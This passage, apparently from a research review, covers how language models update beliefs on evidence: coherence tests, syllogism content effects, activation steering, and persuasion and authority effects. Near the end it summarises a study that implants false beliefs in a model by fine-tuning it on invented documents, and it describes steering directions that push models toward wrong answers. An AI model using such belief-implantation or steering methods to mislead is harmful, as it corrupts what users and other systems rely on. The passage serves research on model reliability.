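The errors nearly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Three of the Qwen models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or a list. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Li and colleagues conclude that models don't store the amount of evidence behind a belief and have to recover it from the text each time they answer. Among commercial models, Claude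 Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms the weight of about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

The form of the text could change the value of the tosses fivefold, even though no one had made them dramatic. An experimenter who rewrites a report as a story therefore can't assume that any difference in a model's response comes from the drama.

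### Results from real biology experiments

Problems about coins test a narrow skill, and scientists rarely know the exact likelihood ratio of a result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need that ratio, because it compares changes in a model's belief with what turned out to be true. Each of its 96,000 problems states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug makes a gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and, after each one, gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

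If a model's changes of belief are the right size, hypotheses for which it has just doubled the odds should turn out true at about twice the odds of similar ones for which it has not. A plot of the real change in odds against the model's change, with both on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the model overreacts.

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for a Qwen3 model answering without reasoning. When that model raised its probability from 50% to 90%, only a rise to about 57% would have been justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still overreacted. Given a true hypothesis and a false one, each would rate the true one higher about three times in four, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. The only slope that Igoe and colleagues could not distinguish from 1 was 0.89, for a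 model they had trained on these problems.

Neglecting the weight of evidence could cause this overreaction, since a large effect in a different kind of cell is strong evidence in Griffin and Tversky's sense but has little weight. The experiment did not test this explanation, though. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, and by that ranking all the models also relied too little on results from other drugs that work in the same way.

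Models also failed to combine results consistently. When a model reads a supporting result and an opposing one together, its log odds should change by the sum of their separate effects. The Qwen3 model's change differed from that sum by an amount equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by almost 6. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found a milder problem in simulated trials, where models convicted more often on stronger evidence but departed from Bayes' rule even when told to follow it.

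### Agreement among a model's own probabilities

Researchers can also look for errors by checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the law of total probability. Under this law, the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in all the possible circumstances, weighted by how probable each circumstance is.

In one of his problems, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One source, a gazette, is either careful or careless, and the records in the prompt imply a 25.8% chance that it is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

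0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He compared the model's direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The table gives the gaps and errors in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The persistent gap is an estimate of the gap that remains after removing the variation caused by rewording the question. It gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the average gap.

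| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly perfect when a problem stated every number and needed only a short calculation. The gaps were largest when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several smaller claims. Asking GLM 5.3 several times and averaging its answers would remove much of its gap, because most of the gap came from rewording. Averaging would help Gemini 3.8 Flash less, because its inconsistencies were more stable.

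Longer reasoning did not make the answers more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900. Within each model, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce smaller gaps. In the coin experiment, by contrast, reasoning gave the models a count they otherwise lacked. All of Potash's models used reasoning, so his result doesn't show that they would do as well without it.

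A large gap is a warning sign, because at least one of the answers behind it must be wrong. Depending on the model, direct answers with a large gap had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those with a small gap. But a small gap doesn't show that the answers are accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were much closer to one another than to the truth, although some of that error came from guessing what number a word like "usually" stood for. A model that believed emotionally moving witnesses too readily could still pass the test if it made the same mistake in all its answers.

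### The conjunction rule in current models

The Linda problem also tests consistency, because it checks whether answers follow the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on this rule in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Haiku's rate reached 15% in Chinese. All these rates are far below that of students, 85% of whom chose "feminist bank teller".

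However, the models may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the options in a choice. Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the original version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. Reversing the order of the options did not change its choices. Each set of 500 responses repeats one problem, so the totals show that Jev's answers were stable but don't measure how often it would fail on new problems.

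*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found a similar weakness in eight models. The models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Disguising the wording of well-known problems lowered performance by more than 20%. A low error rate on the Linda problem is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid the same error in an unfamiliar story.

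In Potash's problems, which used invented names, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to rate combined claims as too probable, given their own answers about the parts. The students had made the same error in the Linda problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the opposite error, rating combined claims as not probable enough.

### Confidence with poor evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked two older OpenAI models questions and recorded their answers and stated confidence. Some prompts included a passage that supported the right answer, and others included a poor substitute. Incomplete evidence was the same passage with about half its sentences missing. Coincidental evidence reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. Irrelevant evidence belonged to a different question. These are the results for science questions:

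| | No evidence | Good | Incomplete | Coincidental | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, confidence | 85% | 94% | 93% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy | 67% | 84% | 77% | 85% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, confidence | 93% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 73% | 92% | 82% | 88% | 70% |

Irrelevant evidence made both models less confident, though it should have changed nothing. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure to follow Bayes' rule. The loss of confidence was partly justified, because the irrelevant text also made the models less accurate. Text from an entirely different field had a smaller effect.

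Coincidental evidence helped both models find the right answer but slightly lowered their stated confidence. Their confidence tended to rise when the researchers measured it from the probability of the answer's words or from agreement among repeated answers. Whether their confidence seemed to reflect the unreliability of the evidence therefore depended on the measure.

A deeper problem with using the experiment to test Bayes' rule is that the models reported confidence in whatever answer they had just given, while the rule describes how the probability of one fixed claim should change. On math problems, a false worked solution raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model probably adopted the false answers and became confident in them. For a proper test, researchers have to state the claim in advance and ask the model for its probability every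 time.

### Putting a price on drama

None of these tests varies how dramatically the evidence is presented. The following design illustrates how a researcher could directly measure the effect of dramatic presentation, and its results are invented.

Half the people in a town have an infection. A test strip turns blue for 80% of infected people. It also turns blue for 80%, 40%, 20% or 10% of uninfected people, depending on the brand, which gives a blue strip a likelihood ratio of 1, 2, 4 or 8. In the plain version of the story, a woman chosen at random used one of these brands and her strip turned blue. The dramatic version adds that she sat on the edge of the bath while her children slept next door, and watched the blue spread until she had to look away. A model reads one version and gives the probability that she is infected.

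Combining both tellings with every likelihood ratio makes this a factorial design. The researcher then fits

logit(p) = α + β·ln(LR) + γ·A

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, and LR is the likelihood ratio. A is 1 for the dramatic telling and 0 for the plain one. β measures the model's response to evidence, and γ measures its response to drama. Since the odds start even, a model that followed Bayes' rule would have an α of 0, a β of 1 and a γ of 0.

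Most of this equation is standard. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes the version introduced by the economist David Grether in 1980, which gives separate weights to the likelihood ratio and the prior odds. The illustration adds a term for drama and omits the prior odds, whose logarithm is 0 when the odds are even.

Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.56 and α is 0. The model would then give these probabilities:

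| Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Plain telling | Dramatic telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| 8 | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Each dramatic telling has the same effect as a plain telling with twice the likelihood ratio. The effect of drama, expressed as a log likelihood ratio, is γ/β = 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, and e^0.7 is about 2. The comparison requires β as well as γ. In a model with the same γ but a β of only 0.2, which hardly responds to evidence, drama would have the same effect as multiplying the likelihood ratio by about 16.

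A dramatic telling might add the same amount to a model's belief whatever the evidence. This would resemble plausibility capture, in which explanations made model judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Or it might magnify the effect of the evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) gave people signals either as draws from an urn or as parts of a story, and estimated how strongly they reacted, with 1 as the correct level. The average was 2.1 for the urn and 3.3 for the story among people whose answers fitted one updating rule, but about 2.1 for both among those whose answers fitted another.

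To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher should include evidence against the infection. With the third brand, a strip that stays white has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. If drama simply adds to belief in the infection, a dramatic account of a white strip will leave the model less sure that the woman is healthy than a plain account would. If drama magnifies evidence, the dramatic account will leave the model more sure. The equation would then need another term, A multiplied by ln(LR), and drama would not be equivalent to any fixed amount of evidence.

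A straight line may also fit poorly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. If models do the same, β will change with the strength of the evidence, and the researcher should compare the two tellings separately at each likelihood ratio.

### What could go wrong

A dramatic rewrite can easily add information. If the woman is shivering in the bathroom, that is a symptom, and a model is right to raise its estimate. One could prevent this by telling the model in the prompt that a writer invented all the details after seeing only the strip's color and brand. The details would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.

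The dramatic version is also longer, and irrelevant detail alone can weaken a judgment. In research that Griffin and Tversky's draft cites, people became less confident that a man was a child abuser when they also learned that he managed a hardware store. The researcher should therefore also compare the dramatic version with a third version of the same length that has dull details, such as the color of the bathroom tiles.

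A model's stated probability may differ from the belief that guides its actions. Li and colleagues compared models' stated estimates with the probabilities they gave to "heads" as the next outcome when continuing a sequence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected the continuation but hardly affected the stated estimate. Telling the model the coin's bias did the opposite. A researcher could therefore also ask for a decision, such as whether to pay for treatment. If an untreated infection costs $100 and treatment costs $30, treatment is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above 30%. By varying the price of treatment, the researcher could find the probability at which the model changes its decision.

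Decisions also depend on things other than belief. Tversky's reports describe experiments with Chip Heath in which people preferred to bet on subjects they knew well, even when they thought a random draw was just as likely to win. In effect, they paid about 20% more for those bets. A model might likewise pay to treat a woman because her story is sad, without rating her as more likely to be infected, much as some models gave more money to one starving child.

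Finally, the model may have reasonable beliefs of its own. If it doubts that a cheap test strip is as accurate as the prompt says, β will be below 1 for a good reason. Such doubts apply equally to both tellings, so they would not produce a γ. But a belief about stories could, because fictional characters who watch a test strip with dread often turn out to be ill, and a model trained on fiction may take the dread as a clue to how the text will end. To check, the researcher could ask in separate conversations how likely the dramatic details would be if the woman were infected and if she were not. If the model rates them equally likely in both cases but still gives a higher probability of infection after reading them, its answers contradict each other.

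## Studies of the model's internal representations

An experiment on a model's answers can show that plausibility or an expert's endorsement changed a judgment, but not how. With open models, researchers can also inspect and alter the calculations that produce an answer. Much of this research uses syllogisms because they have known right answers.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, which researchers call activations. The next layer adjusts these numbers, and after the last layer, the numbers for the final token determine which word the model is likely to write next.

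Researchers treat a model's activations as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to concepts. A simple method is the difference of means. To find a direction for validity, they average the activations for arguments that the model is about to call valid, average those for arguments it is about to call invalid, and subtract the second average from the first.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has only two activations. They average (4, 1) before the answer "valid" and (1, 1) before "invalid". The difference, (3, 0), is the validity direction. When the model judges whether statements are true, the activations average (4, 5) before "true" and (1, 1) before "false", so the plausibility direction is (3, 4). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For these two directions,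 it is (3 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (3 × 5), or 0.6.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. If this reliably changes the answer, the direction influences the answer rather than only correlating with it. In the example, adding the plausibility direction raises the first activation by 3, the same amount as adding the validity direction would, so steering toward "true" also steers toward "valid".

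### Validity and plausibility in ten models

Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated both directions in the ten models whose content effects they had measured. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether single statements were true. The researchers recorded the activations just before each answer and sorted them by the model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

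In the later layers, each direction almost completely controlled the judgment it came from. Adding the validity direction when a model had answered "invalid", or subtracting it when the model had answered "valid", reversed nearly every verdict. Doing the same in the early layers had almost no effect.

The researchers then compared the directions in the layers where steering reversed more than 75% of answers. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.53 to 0.64 (the lower end is given as 0.48 elsewhere in the paper). As controls, they calculated directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one term was broader than another, as "trees" is broader than "pines". These directions had cosine similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

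Steering along the plausibility direction also changed judgments of validity, and steering along the validity direction changed judgments of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, steering this way in at least one layer reversed more than 75% of answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

Finally, Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether models with more closely aligned directions had larger content effects, using 57 combinations of model and prompt, with and without a chain of thought. With the type of prompt held fixed, the content effect was about 0.06 larger for each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity between the directions (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10).

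### Other explanations for the overlap

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility. The results fit that explanation, but the overlap could have other causes.

Sorting arguments by the model's own answers may account for some of the overlap between the validity and plausibility directions. The reported accuracies imply that 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. The difference between the two groups' averages would therefore include some plausibility, even if the model represented the two concepts separately. More biased models would also show more overlap for this reason, which could produce part of the correlation between overlap and content effects. But sorting can't explain all of the overlap. With a chain of thought, the two groups were nearly balanced (53%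 and 49%), yet the similarity between the directions across the models was not significantly different from the similarity without one.

That result also counts against the idea that alignment causes the bias, because the chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without reducing the alignment. The alignment may have persisted because "valid" and "true" both express approval. The researchers measured activations just before the answer, when a model that had written out its reasoning may only have had to state a verdict. The directions might then both reflect a general tendency to approve, which neither control would detect. An unrelated question with an approving answer, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, would be a better control.

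Other researchers have run into this difficulty. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy turned out to capture agreement in general. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues, who found that the effects of steering varied greatly between inputs, and that much of the variation depended on the position and wording of the answer.

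A model may treat two things differently even when its directions for them are very similar. Kumar and Chopra calculated one direction for a verified source's endorsement of a wrong answer and another for a user's endorsement of one. The cosine similarity between them was 0.90 to 0.99, much higher than for validity and plausibility. But in Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 70 percentage points and agreement with the wrong user by only 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and agreement with the user by 42.

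The successful steering between validity and plausibility shows that the overlapping part of their representations can influence both answers, but it does not show that this part causes the errors a model makes without steering. The ten models were all open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may represent these concepts differently.

### The debiasing vector

To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations from the whole validity task, subtracted the average from the whole plausibility task, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at one layer while the models judged arguments without writing out any reasoning. The last two rows of the table follow from the accuracy and content effect they reported:

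| | Qwen2.5-32B, before | Qwen2.5-32B, after | Qwen3-14B, before | Qwen3-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.072 | 0.213 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy where belief and logic agree | 99% | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| Accuracy where they conflict | 64% | 79% | 76% | 95% |

Qwen2.5-32B became less biased but hardly more accurate, because it got more of the conflicting problems right but more of the easy ones wrong. Qwen3-14B improved in both bias and accuracy, but its reported accuracy of 96.70% is the same figure the paper gives for that model with a chain of thought, so one of the two may be a copying error. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best layer using the same problems on which they reported the results, which would make the intervention look somewhat better than it is.

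The researchers suspect that models link validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in the models' training text also have true premises, but they did not test this explanation.

### The syllogism circuit

A direction shows where information is, but not how the model uses it. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) tried to identify the parts of a model that carry out a syllogism. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, which had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". It succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B.

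The researchers replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the argument. They then restored the original activations in one part of the model at a time. If this brought back the preference for C, that part carried information the model needed. They looked mainly at attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

The model reached its answer by correcting a mistake. Some early heads made it more likely to repeat the first premise, which would give the wrong answer, B. Other heads detected that B appeared twice. A head in the middle of the network then lowered the probability of B, and later heads carried information about C to the end of the sentence.

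These heads form a circuit. When the arguments used letters, disabling the circuit impaired the model, but disabling all the other heads did not. The circuit alone also worked well for arguments with true premises, such as "all men are humans" and "all humans are mortal". For arguments with false premises, such as "all pilots are people" and "all people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but not sufficient.

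Kim and colleagues then replaced the subject of the argument. This should make no difference, because the choice between B and C does not depend on whether the subject is men or pilots. The change had almost no effect when the arguments used letters, but when they used real words it lowered the log odds of the right answer by 0.66 on average, which roughly halves the odds. The effect varied widely between problems. The researchers concluded that other heads bring in world knowledge that interferes with the circuit. They inferred the existence of these heads from the whole model's behavior and did not identify them individually.

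The evidence comes from GPT-2 Medium, a weak reasoner that reached 60% accuracy on only four of the 15 valid forms tested. Similar patterns appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and two Pythia models, and a variant appeared in two small Qwen models. All the arguments were valid, so the experiment can't show how a model comes to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. But GPT-2 had no post-training, so human approval can't be the reason its answers depended on the subject.

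### Conditional steering

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested steering as a remedy in eight small models. They subtracted a model's average activations when its verdicts were wrong from its average activations when they were right, then added a fixed multiple of the difference to its activations. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.2% to 73.6%. Gemma 2 9B became less biased but slightly less accurate (85.0% to 83.3%). No multiple they tried helped Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B when the prompt had no worked examples.

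Negative multiples generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and positive ones raised it on invalid arguments. That looks like a change in how readily the model answers "valid", which can raise accuracy without making the model better at distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones. Their measure of the content effect has the same weakness as SemEval's, so correcting a general tendency to answer "valid" would lower the measured effect.

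They therefore developed K-CAST, which chooses the sign separately for each argument. It finds the training arguments with the most similar activations, then steers the model toward "valid" if most of them are valid and toward "invalid" otherwise. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B stayed at 85.3%, although its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

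K-CAST predicts the right answer from labeled examples and then steers the model toward that prediction. The result for Llama shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model's answers did not fully reflect. It doesn't show that the model had started to reason from an argument's form. To find out how much the steering contributes, a researcher would need to compare the final accuracy with that of the predictions alone.

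Valentino and colleagues checked for side effects in three models that they steered by a fixed amount. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 2% to 9% in English and by up to 12% in Chinese. The table shows accuracy on two other reasoning tests:

| | Multi-step deduction, before | After | Logic against factual knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% | 53.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
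| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% | 52.2% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

In the second test, models must recognize when a formally correct inference conflicts with the facts. None of the three models improved on it, which is unsurprising because the steering came from a task where the facts were irrelevant.

### Replacing content with letters

Maraia and colleagues tried to make a model process a syllogism about flowers as if it were about X and Y. They paired each ordinary syllogism with a version that used letters as its terms, then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the model's activations on the letter version from its activations on the ordinary one. The model reads each problem twice. The Abstractors make predictions after the first reading, and the system mixes these into the model's activations during the second.

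Steering raised the six models' average score in English from 58.1 to 97.0 on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and lack of bias. The Abstractors had trained only on English, but the average also rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese. It rose less in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, from 52.0 to 68.4. The gains in other languages suggest that the Abstractors had learned more than patterns of English words.

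Removing the content can't explain all of this improvement, because the same models averaged only about 86 on the syllogisms written in letters. The Abstractors probably also learned to recognize validity. Their training targets came from abstract arguments that the model had judged correctly and that had the same validity as the original, so the targets contained information about the right answer. The arguments came from only 24 logical forms, and the researchers balanced the training and test sets by validity, so both sets probably contained the same forms.

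At the best settings, perplexity rose by up to about 5%. Stronger steering lowered scores on factual subjects such as geography and biology more than scores on algebra and formal logic. A user would therefore want to switch the steering on only for formal problems, since the meaning of the words is part of the evidence in most everyday questions.

### Authority and majorities

Researchers have also looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to social approval. Kumar and Chopra averaged how a verified source's endorsement changed the activations, using both right and wrong answers. Adding this authority direction to prompts that mentioned no source made OLMo-3.1-32B switch to a wrong answer on 59% of the questions it had answered correctly. Three other models switched on 16% to 33% of such questions. A direction from shuffled labels had no effect.

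Removing the direction reduced agreement with wrong sources from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5-27B and from 60% to 44% in GPT-OSS-20B, but hardly changed it in Gemma 4 (59% to 56%). The experiment did not test whether the models could still benefit from correct sources. If their use of correct sources fell equally, the intervention would have made them less responsive to sources in general without improving their judgment.

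The authority direction barely overlapped with directions for emotional tone, and removing the tone directions did not reduce deference. In these short notes, at least, emotional wording did not explain the effect of apparent authority.

Mammen and colleagues found a related direction using text that didn't mention anyone's rank. They wrote correct answers in the styles of experts and novices and calculated the difference in activations. Subtracting this difference made models less susceptible to authoritative endorsements, and adding it made endorsements from people of low rank more persuasive. An expert's style may therefore affect a model in some of the same ways as an expert's title.

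Two studies examined what happens to a model's original answer when it switches to a wrong answer given by others. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the answer suggested by an expert replaces the correct one in a late layer, and does so more completely when the expert has higher rank. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), models that switched to the majority's wrong answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Adding that fact's direction back restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma. The findings are compatible, because a model can lose its answer while keeping a fact that led to it. Some of the students in Asch's experiments also knew the right line but named the wrong one, though this similarity is not evidence that the models felt embarrassed.

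*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable linear direction in two small models for giving in to a user's objections. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, so a single direction for seeking approval may not exist.

### Persuasive passages

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied passages that argued for a wrong answer through logic, credibility or emotion. They asked models from four families factual questions with four answer options, and looked at cases where a passage had changed a model's correct answer. In these cases, they replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a neutral version of the prompt.

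Very few attention heads mattered. In Llama 3, restoring one head's output raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only that head's attention pattern raised it by 42 points. The head copies whichever option it attends to, and the passage shifts its attention to the wrong one. Earlier heads start this process by picking up keywords in the passage, such as "Nigeria" when the passage promotes that answer.

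Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads route information and do not weigh evidence. That describes the heads fairly, but an earlier part of the model could still weigh the evidence. To persuade the model, sound evidence would also have to change which option the model selects, perhaps through the same heads. Because the study did not compare good arguments with bad ones, it can't show that the mechanism is specific to unsupported persuasion.

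*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found something similar in a small case study. Qwen2.5-7B attended much more to the confident conclusions in a persuasive argument than to the reasons for them. Hiding the words that stated the conclusion stopped the model from being persuaded. However, the effect of hiding the conclusion doesn't show that the model neglected the reasons, because even a careful reader would find little to agree with in an argument without a conclusion.

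### Looking for narrative quality

In the syllogism studies, "plausible" meant that a statement was true or fitted common knowledge, such as "some dogs are canines". A moving testimonial and a dull one could make equally plausible claims in this sense, so finding a plausibility direction does not show whether vividness, emotion or a named person makes an account more convincing.

Some research is more closely related to narrative. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained simple classifiers on activations to detect whether persuasion had succeeded and whether an appeal was logical, emotional or based on credibility. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) examines how models handle narrative, and *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) looked for internal features that accompany recurring habits in generated books. But a model can recognize or write a story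 without treating the story's quality as evidence.

No one appears to have published a direction in a model's activations for the quality of a story and tested whether it changes the model's beliefs. Using the invented test strip example, a researcher could subtract the average activations for plain accounts from those for dramatic accounts of the same result, then add the difference to the model's activations while it reads a new plain account. If the model's estimated chance of infection rose for both blue and white strips, the direction would be acting as support for the claim of infection. The researcher would again need dull accounts as long as the dramatic ones to control for length.

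## Evidence on training data and human approval

Finding a direction for story quality would not explain how a model acquired it. The hypothesis is that models learn from human writing, human approval, or both to treat narrative appeal as evidential support. Testing this properly requires comparing two models that differ only in the training suspected of causing the effect. Most of the evidence is weaker because it shows only that a trained model makes the same mistakes as people. This fits the hypothesis, but the model could also have developed those mistakes independently, because relying on content usually gives the right answer.

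GPT-2's results on syllogisms showed that a content effect can arise without training on human approval. Comparing two LLaMA versions on donations to a named child gave much less clear evidence about what post-training adds.

### Retelling chains

Psychologists study which parts of a story survive retelling by having people pass it along from memory, as in the game of telephone. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran a similar test on an early version of ChatGPT. They asked it for a shorter summary of a story, then a summary of that summary, and then one more. They ran five such chains in each of five experiments, using material that other researchers had already tested on people, and registered their predictions in advance.

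In one story, a girl flying to Australia sits near a man with a nasty cold but also gets upgraded to business class. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative events than of the positive ones. It also favored social information over other facts (by 32 points), threats over other statements about a product (by 52 points), and details that fitted gender stereotypes over details that didn't (by 6 points). People had shown the same preferences.

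ChatGPT was never asked whether any detail was true, and an accurate summary can include a source's false claims, so keeping a detail doesn't show that ChatGPT judged it true. Some of its preferences were also sensible. The threats came from a report meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying a product such as a running shoe, and a strap that can sprain an ankle matters more to a buyer than fabric that may smell.

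One result bears more directly on belief. In the flight story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could mean that he is helping her or stealing from her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such ambiguous details negatively, as people had, and so added claims the story didn't contain.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield inferred that the preferences came from the training text, since a language model has no evolved instincts. But the only model they tested had also gone through post-training, and they didn't compare it with one trained on different text.

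Later experiments have changed the design too much to be exact replications. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a 195-word news article about library repairs 100 times in a row. Over 100 such chains, an average of about 9 of the article's 26 facts and qualifications survived. The final texts kept the story's outline and always named the city, but most of the percentages, quotations and hedges that would help a reader judge the story disappeared within a few steps.

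Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that losing the hedges makes claims sound more certain. But in their next experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners, written in tones from very cautious to absolutely certain, all moved toward the same moderate confidence.

Strong emotions also faded. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, a post expressing disgust about an old job went from 1.0 to 4.1. This is compatible with ChatGPT's tendency to keep bad news, because a summary can keep negative events and describe them calmly. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events remained, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated how the text sounded.

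Neither study separates the two stages of training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did so by running chains with two versions of Mixtral-8x7B and of Llama 3 70B, one with post-training and one without. To estimate where a property such as positivity was heading, they fitted a line:

value at the end of the chain = I + s × value at the start

If s is between −1 and 1, running chain after chain leads to I/(1 − s) from any starting point. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, texts would settle at 0.5 however gloomy they were at first.

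Post-training made the texts settle at a shorter length and a higher reading difficulty, but it hardly changed the levels of positivity or toxicity they settled at. The pull toward a particular tone therefore seems to come mostly from text prediction. This comparison isolates the effect of post-training on the tone of the text, but not on the models' beliefs.

### Fiction and invented documents

Researchers can also find out what one kind of text contributes by training a model without it. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early Google model that predicts missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels, with 2 billion words each. The version trained on novels was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. This comparison isolates the effect of fiction on word prediction, but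 it does not test belief. Researchers could use the same design to test the hypothesis directly by training one model on text full of persuasive testimonials and another on text without them, then having both estimate the chance of infection in the test strip example.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did measure beliefs. For each of 24 false claims of varying plausibility, the researchers further trained an already post-trained model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 invented documents (such as news articles and textbook passages) that all supported the claim. The claims included that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

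The model adopted most of the plausible claims. It used them in related tasks, defended them against another model, and usually kept to them when told that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. Longer reasoning made little difference in a separate test on Qwen3-32B. Training on the absurd claims had a weaker effect. After training on the gravity claim, the model used the false law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

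The probability the original model assigned to a false claim predicted fairly well whether the training would succeed (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). This influence of plausibility isn't an error in itself, since a claim that is less probable to begin with needs stronger evidence.

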